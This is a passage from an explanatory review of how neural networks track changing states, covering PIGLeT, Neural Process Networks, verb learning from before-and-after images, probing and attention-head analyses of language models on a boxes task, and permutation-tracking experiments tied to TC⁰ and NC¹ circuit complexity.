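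The design also lets researchers separate parsing errors from simulation errors. On the validation examples, PIGLeT scored 81.8% when it had to interpret a sentence and 89.3% when the researchers gave it the action directly, so the executor was wrong about more than a tenth of objects even when it had the right action.

PIGLeT could also describe its predictions in English, but these sentences were a less reliable guide to what it had predicted than its list of attributes. In one example, the robot turns on a coffee machine with a mug in it. The predicted attributes correctly included a hot, full mug, while the generated sentence mentioned only that the machine was on. Human judges rated how faithful such sentences were to what had happened on a scale from −1 to 1, and PIGLeT's averaged 0.22, compared with 0.71 for sentences written by people.

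### Learning verbs from before and after

Both systems needed people to decide in advance which properties mattered. Images can avoid this, because a photograph of an open door shows the result of opening it without needing an attribute called "open". Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, trained a single transformer on triples of an image from before an action, a sentence describing the action, and an image from after it. They used the model to study how predicting the effects of actions helps it learn words.

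Most of the experiments used 488,703 artificial examples. A language model proposed actions for ordinary photographs, and an image generator edited each photograph to show the result. The transformer started with some visual training but no language training. It was then trained on up to three tasks: naming the action from both images, predicting the edited image from the original and a sentence describing the action, and reconstructing the original from the edited image and the sentence. The last two are the simulation tasks.

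The researchers then gave the model both images and measured its surprisal at the verb in the correct sentence:

surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | images, preceding words)

A verb with a probability of 1 in 256 has a surprisal of 8 bits, and lower is better. For verb-noun combinations absent from training, such as "slice" with "banana", average verb surprisal was 8.53 bits when the model trained only on naming actions. It fell to 8.05 bits when half of the training went to simulation, split equally between the two directions. This corresponds to a rise in probability from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 265, so the model still predicted verbs poorly. With another way of scoring the predicted images, the same mixture of tasks made almost no difference (8.59 to 8.57 bits), although reconstructing before-images alone reduced surprisal to 7.89 bits.

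Simulation sped up verb learning more than noun learning. In the best cases, verbs got halfway to their final surprisal in about a third fewer training steps, and nouns in about a tenth fewer. One would expect this if a single image is often enough to learn what a banana is but not what slicing is. But in a separate experiment on real videos, nouns eventually gained about as much as verbs, so the difference may mostly be in learning speed.

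Ma and colleagues also distinguished result verbs, such as "open" and "slice", from manner verbs, such as "stir" and "rub", which describe how somebody does something. Before-and-after images show results well but leave out most of the movement. With the balanced mixture, result verbs took about 28% fewer steps to learn and manner verbs less than 5% fewer. Final surprisal improved by similar amounts, 0.63 bits for result verbs and 0.58 for manner verbs. On real videos the improvements differed more, at 0.28 bits for result verbs and 0.15 for manner verbs.

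Simulation helped partly because the actions matched their outcomes, not only because the model got more practice with images. Models trained on the correct sentences in the simulation tasks were consistently more sensitive to whether the after-image fitted the word than models trained with those sentences shuffled among examples that shared a before-image.

Another check slightly weakens the evidence that the models understand change. For the model trained to reconstruct before-images, swapping the after-image for an unrelated one raised verb surprisal in new combinations by 3.85 bits, while swapping the before-image raised it by only 0.20 bits. That model named actions almost entirely from their results, as a person might guess "slice" from a plate of banana slices. The edited photographs probably encouraged this, since the image generator was instructed to make each result recognisable.

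Ma and colleagues' model handles one action at a time. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to plan several steps. It expresses a robot's movements as phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and a small language model predicts the vectors that an image encoder would produce for the next camera image. A planner uses these predictions to compare many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to an image of the goal. A single model trained on several simulated and real environments succeeded in 72.1% of attempts on average across five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method, which used a separate model for each environment. LaLa-World's predictions have no named attributes, so a person can't read from them whether a cup will break, as they could with PIGLeT.

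### What "more interpretable" meant

Bosselut and colleagues described their network's internal representations as more interpretable than those of existing alternatives. They were easier to interpret because each ingredient had its own named slot and the classifiers' outputs were in ordinary words. The weights also showed which verbs and ingredients the network had selected, so a reader could see that it had put only the jalapeños on the pizza.

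The designers chose all these names. The classifiers learned from human labels, and when the researchers kept only a quarter of the training labels, the F1 score for state changes on the development recipes fell from 50.6 to 2.5. The classifiers cover only six properties, so they can't show whether dough has risen or milk has gone off. The labels can also be debatable. The recipe dictionary defines "wash" by its result, clean, but Ma and colleagues class it as a manner verb, presumably because one can wash a shirt without getting it clean.

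The operator was much harder to interpret. The vector for "cut" was close to those for "slice", "carve" and "chop", and the vector for "boil" was close to those for "steam" and "simmer". This suggests that the network treats the verbs in each group alike, but it doesn't explain how the network changes its representation of a carrot when somebody cuts it. That change depends on the 27,000 unlabelled numbers in W.

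Some simple algebra shows why studying those numbers one by one would not help much. Leave out ReLU and b, and let A be the matrix for some action. A classifier then computes UAe. Now take any invertible matrix M, and replace every ingredient vector e with Me, every action matrix A with MAM⁻¹, and U with UM⁻¹. The classifier gets

(UM⁻¹)(MAM⁻¹)(Me) = UAe

which is the same as before, although almost every number in the system may be different. A single entry of A therefore has no meaning of its own. ReLU rules out most of these replacements, but one could still put the 30 numbers in a different order throughout the network without changing any prediction.

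Setting the state of a Neural Process Network is awkward for a related reason. The network has no single number for cleanliness, so changing a tomato's vector until the classifier labels it "dirty" might also change its shape or temperature. In KARMA, a user can simply put a token in the place for slippery ground. PIGLeT also offers a better way, at least in principle, because a user can decode the object into a list of attributes, change "broken" from false to true, and encode it again.

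Later work on image classifiers has shown that such labels can be misleading even when they are accurate. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have named, then bases its final answer on those predictions. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that these models sometimes do better than an ideal predictor could with the true properties alone, so their predicted values must carry extra information. This problem is known as concept leakage. Correcting a value by hand can remove the extra information and make the final answer worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of training on supplied concepts. The Neural Process Network has even less protection against it, since each later step uses all 30 numbers in an ingredient's vector, regardless of what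 the classifiers predict.

In *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), designers still supply the vocabulary. A language model for a cooking game writes out the state before and after each action, using only facts from a fixed list, such as which room an object is in. The written state is easier to read than a vector, but it has the same limit as the six properties, because it can't include facts that aren't on the list.

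*LEON* (2026) also learns actions as matrices. It builds each change of state from a set of learned matrices that all steps share, and the action helps determine how much of each to use. This is quite close to the design of W, and the matrices still have no names. Accurate predictions don't show what such an operator has learned, either. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that a learned model can be useful for planning without having identified the true state or the true effect of an action, and asks when prediction is enough to identify them.

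In very simple worlds, the operator can be readable without any labels. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trained a network on images of a dot that moves by a given distance across and up. The network had 64 numbers to represent each image but effectively used only two dimensions, and each action became a shift in a particular direction. Making two moves in a row corresponded to adding their shifts. The training did not explicitly require this structure. The researchers knew what to look for because the dot's true rule is also addition, but nobody has a comparably simple formula for what baking does to a muffin mix.

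## Objects moved between boxes, and how language models find the answer

The Neural Process Network had a slot for each ingredient, so researchers knew where to find its state. An ordinary language model has no such slots, and nobody trains it specifically to track objects. Kim and Schuster therefore designed a simple task about objects in boxes to test whether such a model can track changes. Other researchers have since used the task to study how models arrive at their answers. They found that the models work quite differently from the hand-written program for the crates. The models do most of the computation only when the question arrives, and when somebody removes an object from one box, they tend to treat it as gone from every box.

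### Seven boxes and up to twelve changes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, give a typical example. The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the clock and the jar are in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin, which stay where they are. Three instructions follow:

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
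| At the start | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | nothing | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The model gets the description and the instructions, but not the table. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order.

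Kim and Schuster wanted to rule out the shortcuts that had made the beaker results look better than they were. They picked the objects at random from a list of 100, so general knowledge about where people keep things doesn't help. No instruction in the basic version empties a whole box, because a word like "drain" would reveal the result. They asked about all seven boxes at the start and again after each of 12 changes, for a total of 91 questions per scenario. They also reported accuracy separately by the number of changes to the box, since a model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying its description.

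In 2023, GPT-3 and the smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial contents. Only the GPT-3.5 models did clearly better than a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned with the box. The best-known one was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on a large amount of program code, and Kim and Schuster suspected this was why they did better. A program's variables keep changing value, so a model that learns to predict code has to track them.

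*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this on pairs of open models, one of which had received extra training on code. The extra code clearly helped the DeepSeek model and the larger Llama 2 models, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters (learned weights) trained on both code and instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right. An average over all boxes would be misleading, because the original Llama with 7 billion parameters got 97.9% of the unchanged boxes right but only 4.3% of the changed ones.

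### People, small models and newer ones

The box task can seem more like running a program than reading a story. Drożdż and Heilbron instead wrote short stories about somebody tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket and notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. They gave such stories to 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object ended up.

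People found this surprisingly hard. When they had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% for a single object in a single place to 65.0% for three objects with interleaved moves. When they only had to choose between answers, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. The researchers gave language models an equivalent of this easier test. Each model saw two endings, in which the character later picks up the object from either the right place or a wrong one, and was counted as correct if it gave the right ending a higher probability. A model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and models with about 70 billion did far better.

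The result for the small model is easy to overstate. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and in several of the published examples the wrong ending names a place that the story never mentions. In one, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and in the wrong ending she takes it out of a drawer. A model could prefer the right ending just because the word "bag" appears in the story. The small models of the same family did no better than chance when they had to name the place themselves. People also worked under time pressure and apparently from memory, while a model can use the whole story throughout.

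Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd choices such as a volcano changed the models' accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't simply relying on which objects usually go where. The results also suggest that the box task exaggerated how much code a model needs in training. They can't show that it needs none, because the small models' training data included some code.

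Newer models have little trouble with direct changes of this sort. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models lists of instructions that assigned colours, locations or statuses to three people or things. The models got about 90% of the questions right, and GPT-5.2 made no errors in 90 questions. In another test, the instructions added or subtracted points, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Average accuracy there was 31.7% after three to seven updates. GPT-5.2 got 56 of the 60 questions right. Some Claude models scored very low, partly because a strict length limit cut off their answers.

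In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reported a similar pattern for leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models. The models did well when each update gave a variable a new value, but got worse over long sequences when an update depended on the old value or swapped two variables. Neither study used the box task. Putting a watch into a named box is most like giving a variable a new value, so the leading models would probably do well on short versions of the task.

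### No running list of contents

A programmer would naturally solve the box task by keeping a table of each box's contents and updating it after every instruction. If a language model did something similar, a probe should be able to read the contents of all seven boxes from its activations. Tang and colleagues looked for such a table mainly in CodeLlama-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code. They repeated the main experiments on the larger, newer Llama-3.1-70B.

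They trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the" of the question. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, then picks the answer with the highest sum.

- One set had to give the location of every object. It had 100 probes, one per object, and each chose among the seven boxes and "not present". In the example, the probe for the clock should choose Box 2 and the probe for the jar should choose "not present".
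- The other set had to give the contents of the queried box only. It also had 100 probes, and each answered yes or no. If the question is about Box 1, only the probes for the peach, the watch and the apple should answer yes.

Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, so a probe can easily get them right by answering "not present". The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on only the objects the text mentions. On these, the probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for the queried box reached almost 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations contained some information about the objects in the other boxes, but very little about where those objects were.

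This suggests that the model assembles the contents of one box when the question names it, rather than keeping an up-to-date list for all seven, as a programmer's table would. It is a bit like keeping receipts and adding up the relevant ones when somebody asks about an account.

The figure of almost 90% somewhat overstates how accurate the probes are. Most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered no would be right quite often. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were really there. These results show the contents only roughly, but they are still much better than what the researchers found elsewhere in the text.

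They also considered whether the model updates a box's contents at each instruction that affects it. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for instance, the activations at the "1" might represent the peach and the watch together. Probes at these box numbers again had high accuracy (88%), but only 13% of the objects the probes predicted to be in a box were there, or 15% with Llama-3.1-70B.

Tang and colleagues trained probes for the contents of Box 1 before the last change, and found that these became readable in roughly the same layers as the final contents. If the model worked through the changes one by one after the question arrived, using successive layers as steps, the previous contents should be easiest to read in an earlier layer than the final ones. The result is what one would expect if the model instead gathers information from all the relevant instructions at once.

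These experiments can't exclude every kind of running record. A linear probe at one word could miss a record that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over many words. The researchers also tried several other words in the question and the full stop after the last instruction, but "the" gave the best results. If they are right that the model keeps no running record, somebody who wants to inspect all seven boxes halfway through a text can't read off the contents and would have to ask the model about each box.

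### Finding an object by its position in the text

To gather information from earlier words, a transformer uses attention heads, small units that work in parallel within each layer. For the word at position i, a head computes a list of numbers q_i, called a query. For each position j up to i, it computes a key k_j and a value v_j. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives position j the weight

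α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

and its output at position i is Σ_j α_ij v_j. If the query matches one key much better than the others, nearly all the weight goes to that position, and the head in effect copies its value.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a way of retrieving information with these heads called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits next to the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes where the model needs the answer. The pointer supplies the query and the address supplies the key, so when they match, attention brings the payload to the pointer's position.

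In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills one with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, the reference information is the order in which things appear: first or second character, first or second container, first or second drink. Connecting a character, a container and a drink is an example of entity binding. To answer a question about Carla's container, the model first uses the order of the character and the container to find that the answer is the second drink. It then uses "second drink" as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

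An intervention supports this account. The researchers took a story with the answer "coffee" and another whose answer, "tea", was the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the same place in the first. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because by then the activations contained the drink itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both prompts but was the first drink in the story that received the activations. At that stage, the activations must have contained the drink's position rather than its name.

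Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would learn this method. During training, it processes a text without access to what comes next, so working out the answer to every possible question would be wasteful. It can instead label the information that might matter and retrieve it when a question makes it relevant. In these stories, though, nobody empties or refills a container after the first drink goes in.

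The box task adds such changes, and Tang and colleagues found that the model handles "put" in much the same way. They ran CodeLlama-13B on a text and on a copy with all the objects replaced. Then they transferred the outputs of individual attention heads from one run to the other and measured how much the score of the right object changed. For the instruction to put the watch into Box 1, the important heads do four things:

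1. In early layers, at the "1" in the instruction, they collect the position of the watch in the order of objects.
2. In middle layers, at the "1" in the question, they find the earlier "1" and collect this position.
3. At the final "the" of the question, they copy the position from the nearby "1".
4. In later layers, still at the final "the", they use the position to find the watch and raise its score as the next word.

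The model uses the same procedure for the peach, which was in Box 1 from the start. For both objects, many of the same heads pass on the position and fetch the word at the end of the question. The heads that connect each object to its box are mostly different, but when the researchers swapped them, each set could largely replace the other.

In another test, Box 1 held an apple from the start and then received a photo, so the right answer was the apple and the photo. A second text had different objects in a different order, and its right answer was the object described second and the object put in a box first. When the researchers copied activations from the second text into the first, the model tended towards the jade and the map. Both were in other boxes in the first text, but the jade was the second object described and the map was the first object put in a box. As with the beer, the copied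 activations gave the model the positions of the right objects in the second text, not the first.

The procedure often gives only part of the answer. In texts with one "put" instruction, CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first 91% of the time, but gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually named the objects from either the description or the instruction, rarely both. Tang and colleagues traced the heads only on texts where the model's first word was right, so the four steps describe only how it finds one object in a box.

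### A removal that applies to every box

"Remove" is harder to study because success means that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues first compared the model's scores for each object with and without a removal in the text. Most objects' scores rose with a removal, perhaps because the instruction made it clearer that the next word should be an object. The removed object's score rose much less, so that object dropped down the list of likely words. The drop was largest when the object was removed from the queried box. But an object removed from another box also dropped relative to the rest, although that removal should not have affected the answer.

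The researchers suspected that the model attaches a kind of tag to removed objects. They trained probes to tell whether an object was in a given box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. Within a removal instruction, the probes could read this information at both the object's name and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The readout at the box number was more accurate, and it could have supported a correct rule that removes the jar from Box 2 only.

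To find out what the model actually used, the researchers erased the tag. Suppose that a probe detects it with a list of weights w, and that h is the list of activations at some word. The erased version is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

This gives w · h′ = 0, so the probe can no longer detect anything, and leaves the parts of h that don't point along w unchanged. The researchers' probes had several such lists of weights, and they removed all of these directions together.

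Erasing the tag at the object's name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even in many layers at once, and neither did pushing the activations towards "in the box". The information about which box had lost the object was readable, but the model didn't seem to use it. It relied on a tag that effectively indicated only that the object was gone.

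For "put", by contrast, erasing the record that the watch was in Box 1 had its clearest effect at the box number. There, the model stopped naming the watch but still named the other contents. The model therefore connects a new object to a particular box but removes an object from every box.

"Move" combines the two. The model connects the apple to its new box and also tags it as removed, since it has left the old one. A tag that worked everywhere should also hide the apple in its new box, and it is unclear why it doesn't. The connection to the new box may outweigh the tag. Tang and colleagues looked for the heads that act on the removal tag but could not identify them, so this part of the explanation is incomplete.

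### The pill in Box 3

In the crates program's terms, removal should depend on both an object and a container, but the language model behaves more as if it depended on the object alone. No question in the original box task can be used to detect the difference, because each kind of object is in only one box. If the only pill is in Box 0, removing the pill from Box 0 has the same result as removing all pills.

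Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which the results differ. In one, Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. Somebody removes the pill from Box 0, and the model has to say what is in Box 3. The right answer is the jar and the pill. But the removal instruction has tagged the word "pill" without effectively linking the tag to Box 0. Although the model can find both objects connected to Box 3, the tag lowers the score of "pill", so the model may name only the jar.

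CodeLlama-13B left out the second pill in 56% of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. The researchers also tested two other situations, with 300 texts for each. For the texts in which an object was wrongly missing, they then erased the removal tag in a single layer and checked whether the object came back.

| | Object missing, 13B | Object missing, 70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
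| The pill leaves Box 0, but another pill is in Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| The peach leaves Box 1, then somebody puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pill case is the clearest because nobody could think the writer meant something else. The instruction about the hat is odd because Box 0 contains no hat, so a person might reasonably think the writer meant Box 3. A model that drops the hat could be making the same guess.

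For the peach, the model must also account for the order of the instructions, which may be why erasing the tag helped the smaller model so little. The larger model almost never lost the peach. It would have failed often if the tag always hid removed objects, so it must have some way of giving priority to the later instruction. Its repair rate of 50% means little because it comes from at most about four texts.

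Some of the smaller model's errors may have nothing to do with the tag, since the model also left out about 17% of the correct objects after ordinary removals. But erasing the tag brought back the pill in almost three quarters of the failures, so the tag was probably responsible for most of them. These figures come from the layer that worked best in each situation, and a layer chosen in advance might not do as well. The repair also requires knowing which removal to cancel, because erasing every removal tag would bring back objects that really had left their box.

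Looking inside the model was useful here because it predicted errors the standard test could not have revealed. The researchers inferred a faulty rule from the activations, wrote texts on which that rule should fail, and found that the model failed on them. These failures are stronger evidence that the model uses the rule than a probe's accuracy alone. The case also shows that a model can score well on a task with a rule that is correct only within that task.

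The rule may be much less important in current models. Meta released CodeLlama in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024. All three kinds of error were less common in the larger of the two, and neither wrote out intermediate steps in the experiments, as newer models often do. The prompts were also unusually bare. After a single change to a box, Llama-3.1-70B gave its complete contents only 28.8% of the time without worked examples, compared with 91.3% when the prompt included two. But the broader pattern, in which a removal from one box makes the model less likely to name an object in another, appeared in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that the researchers checked, including some without special training on code. It often persisted when the prompt included examples.

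### What the 2021 probes had found

Li and colleagues seemed to find in BART and T5 the kind of record that Tang and colleagues could not find. Kim and Schuster's reanalysis removes much of this conflict, because the probe nearly always failed on beakers that required real tracking. The original results already looked weaker for whole situations than for single beakers, as the best probe got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases.

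The type of model also matters. BART and T5 process a text with an encoder, in which the activations at each word can depend on both earlier and later words. The activations at the words that introduce a beaker can therefore carry information about what happens to it later, and Li and colleagues probed those activations. In CodeLlama and Llama, as in most current language models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. The activations for "the peach is in Box 1" are the same whether or not somebody later removes the peach, so any updated record would have to be in the activations at later words.

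Within the encoder, the information about a beaker was fairly local. When Li and colleagues read a beaker's contents from single words, the words in its own description worked best, especially the colour. Words that described other beakers were barely better than always guessing the most common result. The pattern was much weaker in TextWorld, a collection of generated text games with rooms, doors and containers. A probe on T5 correctly identified the state of 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects there, compared with 81.8% for guessing the most common state. Reading an object's state from the words for another, randomly chosen object lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

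The tasks also differed in how much information it was useful for the models to keep ready. Li and colleagues had trained theirs to predict the next instruction, which might involve any beaker, whereas a box question names one box. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the probe on T5 was correct for 74.1% of beakers without that training and 75.5% with it. The probe reached 64.9% on a network with random weights, so T5's original training on ordinary text added about nine points and the later training just over one.

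## Shuffled sequences and the number of changes a transformer can follow

In the box task, an instruction to move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 names both the object and its new place. In a cup-shuffling game, "swap the left cup with the middle one" names only positions, so which cups move depends on all the earlier swaps. Researchers use abstract versions of this game to study how many changes a transformer can follow, and by what method.

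### Three cups and four swaps

Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and there is a ball under A.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | B | C |
| Swap left and middle | B | A | C |
| Swap middle and right | B | C | A |
| Swap left and middle | C | B | A |
| Swap middle and right | C | A | B |

The ball ends up in the middle. The order of the swaps matters. The first two produce the row B, C, A, but in the opposite order they would produce C, A, B.

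Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation, and doing one after another is called composing them. The six permutations of three cups, including the one that leaves every cup in place, form S₃, and the 120 permutations of five cups form S₅. Every permutation can be undone, so changing a single move in a sequence always changes the final arrangement. A model therefore can't ignore any of the moves, whereas in the box task most instructions don't involve the box in the question.

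A shuffle can also compute a logical "and". Suppose somebody makes the first and third swaps in the table only if it is raining, and the second and fourth only if it is cold. If only one of these is true, the same swap happens twice and the cups return to where they began. The row ends as C, A, B only if it is both raining and cold, so the final arrangement shows whether both are true.

To build longer formulas, one can replace each swap with a sequence of this kind. With three cups this soon fails, because each sequence leaves the cups rotated, and two rotations of three cups give the same result in either order, so they cancel out when combined this way. With five cups, one can choose shuffles that never cancel, however deeply the formula is nested. David Barrington used this idea in 1986 to prove that many other problems, such as evaluating logical formulas, can be translated into tracking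 five shuffled objects. Li, Guo and Andreas therefore use shuffles as a model of state tracking in general in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025).

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

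- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input is. The gates can count, so a gate might output 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of gates to the longest path.

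Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. A transformer resembles a TC⁰ circuit because it has a fixed number of layers, and an attention head computes a weighted average over all earlier words, which is a kind of counting. Theorists have proved that several idealised versions of the transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results depend on modelling choices, including the form of attention and the precision of the numbers.

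Tracking five shuffled objects is complete for NC¹, which means that it is in NC¹ and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through sequences of every length in one pass.

Three cups are easier, because counting is enough. Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. Every permutation of three places moves a cup from place p to place δp + r, where δ is 1 or −1 and the result is the remainder after division by 3. Swapping left and middle is −p + 1, and swapping middle and right is −p. A cup that starts at p₀ is therefore at this place after T moves:

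p_T = δ₁δ₂…δ_T p₀ + Σ_t (δ_{t+1}…δ_T) r_t (mod 3)

For the ball, p₀ is 0. All four moves have δ = −1, with r values of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is the same as 1 when counting in threes, so the ball is in the middle. Each sign depends only on whether the number of later swaps is odd or even. A circuit can find all the signs at once by counting and then add up the terms, so a longer sequence needs no extra depth. Li, Guo and Andreas sketch a similar method. A version with more rounds of counting works for four cups, but S₅ is the smallest collection of permutations that doesn't break down into such rounds.

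### Has anyone proved that the two classes differ?

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but the question was still open in August 2026. AI systems have since solved several famous problems in the field, though apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results up to early October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle it either, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie within P.

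The popular assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could be false. Many results rested on another assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a certain logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. If TC⁰ and NC¹ also turned out to be equal, some constant-depth circuit could track five cups, but it might be impractically large, and training would still have to find it.

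The theoretical limit also applies only to sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a particular model tracking five cups through 100 moves. The number of moves a model can follow depends on the method it learns. If each layer applied one move, a model with 12 layers could follow 12 moves. If each layer merged neighbouring results in pairs, the same model could in principle follow 2¹² = 4,096 moves.

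### Merging moves in a tree

The cup swaps can be merged in pairs. The first two swaps in the table together send the left cup to the far right and shift the other two one place to the left. The third and fourth swaps do the same. Anyone can work out both pairs at the same time, without knowing which cup is where. Applying the combined move twice to A, B, C gives B, C, A and then C, A, B, as before.

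This is possible because composition is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Li, Guo and Andreas call the resulting method the associative algorithm. After layer l, the activations at each position represent the combined effect of the last 2^l moves, or of all the moves so far if there are fewer. A sequence of 100 moves needs seven layers, since 2^7 is 128.

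To test whether models learn this, the researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million for five objects. They trained transformers to output the arrangement after every move. Most of the detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some from scratch.

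They considered four possible methods. A model might apply one move per layer, merge moves in a tree, or do everything within a fixed number of layers, as the counting method for three cups does. The fourth method, the parity-associative algorithm, first finds the parity of the final arrangement. A permutation has odd parity if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even parity otherwise, so the model only has to check whether the number of odd moves is odd. In the cups example there are four swaps, so the result must be one of the three even arrangements (A B C, B C A or C A B). The model then uses a tree to work out which one it is.

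Every model whose method the researchers could identify used one of the two tree-based algorithms. They found no sign of models applying one move per layer, and no model that did the whole computation in a fixed number of layers, even for three objects, where a method for doing so exists. A proof that a network could implement a method evidently doesn't mean that training will produce it.

### How probes and patching tell them apart

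For each layer, the researchers trained one probe to read the arrangement from the activations and another to read only its parity. If a model applied one move per layer, the arrangement probe should be right about the first four of 100 arrangements after layer 4 and the first six after layer 6. With merging, it should be right about the first 16 after layer 4 and the first 64 after layer 6. The accuracy of the arrangement probes rose roughly exponentially with depth, which fits merging.

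The parity probes distinguished the two algorithms. In parity-first models, they became accurate within the first few layers. With three objects, the arrangement probe in those layers gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the activations contained only its parity. In models that only merged, parity became readable at the last layer or not at all. A linear probe can therefore fail to find parity even in a model that tracks the whole arrangement correctly.

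To test what the models used, Li, Guo and Andreas ran each model on a sequence and on a copy with a different first move. While the model processed the altered copy, they overwrote its activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later position, with those from the original run. They then measured how far the answer moved back towards the original one:

recovery = (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered)

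Here D is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. Recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

Before any merging, the information about the first move is only at the first position, so restoring that position is enough. After one merge, the information the model needs is at the second position, after two merges it is at the fourth, and so on. The stretch of positions the researchers had to restore should therefore double in length with each layer. The models that only merged showed this pattern.

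Parity-first models showed it only when the original and altered sequences ended in arrangements of the same parity. When the parities differed, patching in the middle layers restored part of the answer but left the parity wrong, because by then the model had passed the altered parity on to the last position, which the patch did not change. The patching and probing results indicated the same algorithm for each model.

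The attention heads also fit this account. Parity-first models had heads in their early layers that attended mostly to odd moves. In one such model for three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd moves at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the highest-scoring head in a model that only merged. Attention in the merging models looked roughly like a tree with extra and crossing branches. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using one of these algorithms must show the corresponding patterns, but the patterns don't prove it uses exactly that algorithm.

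The second stage of the parity-first method is less well understood. In models trained on three objects, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism in the activations, with the odd ones at one end and the even ones at the other. The pairing of odd and even arrangements across the prism varied between training runs. With five objects, the structure was much less regular. Knowing the parity also helps less with five objects, because it still leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements possible.

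### Where each method breaks down

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. If depth were the only limit, a 12-layer model that merges moves could follow far more than 100 moves, so the practical limit seems to come from what the model learned.

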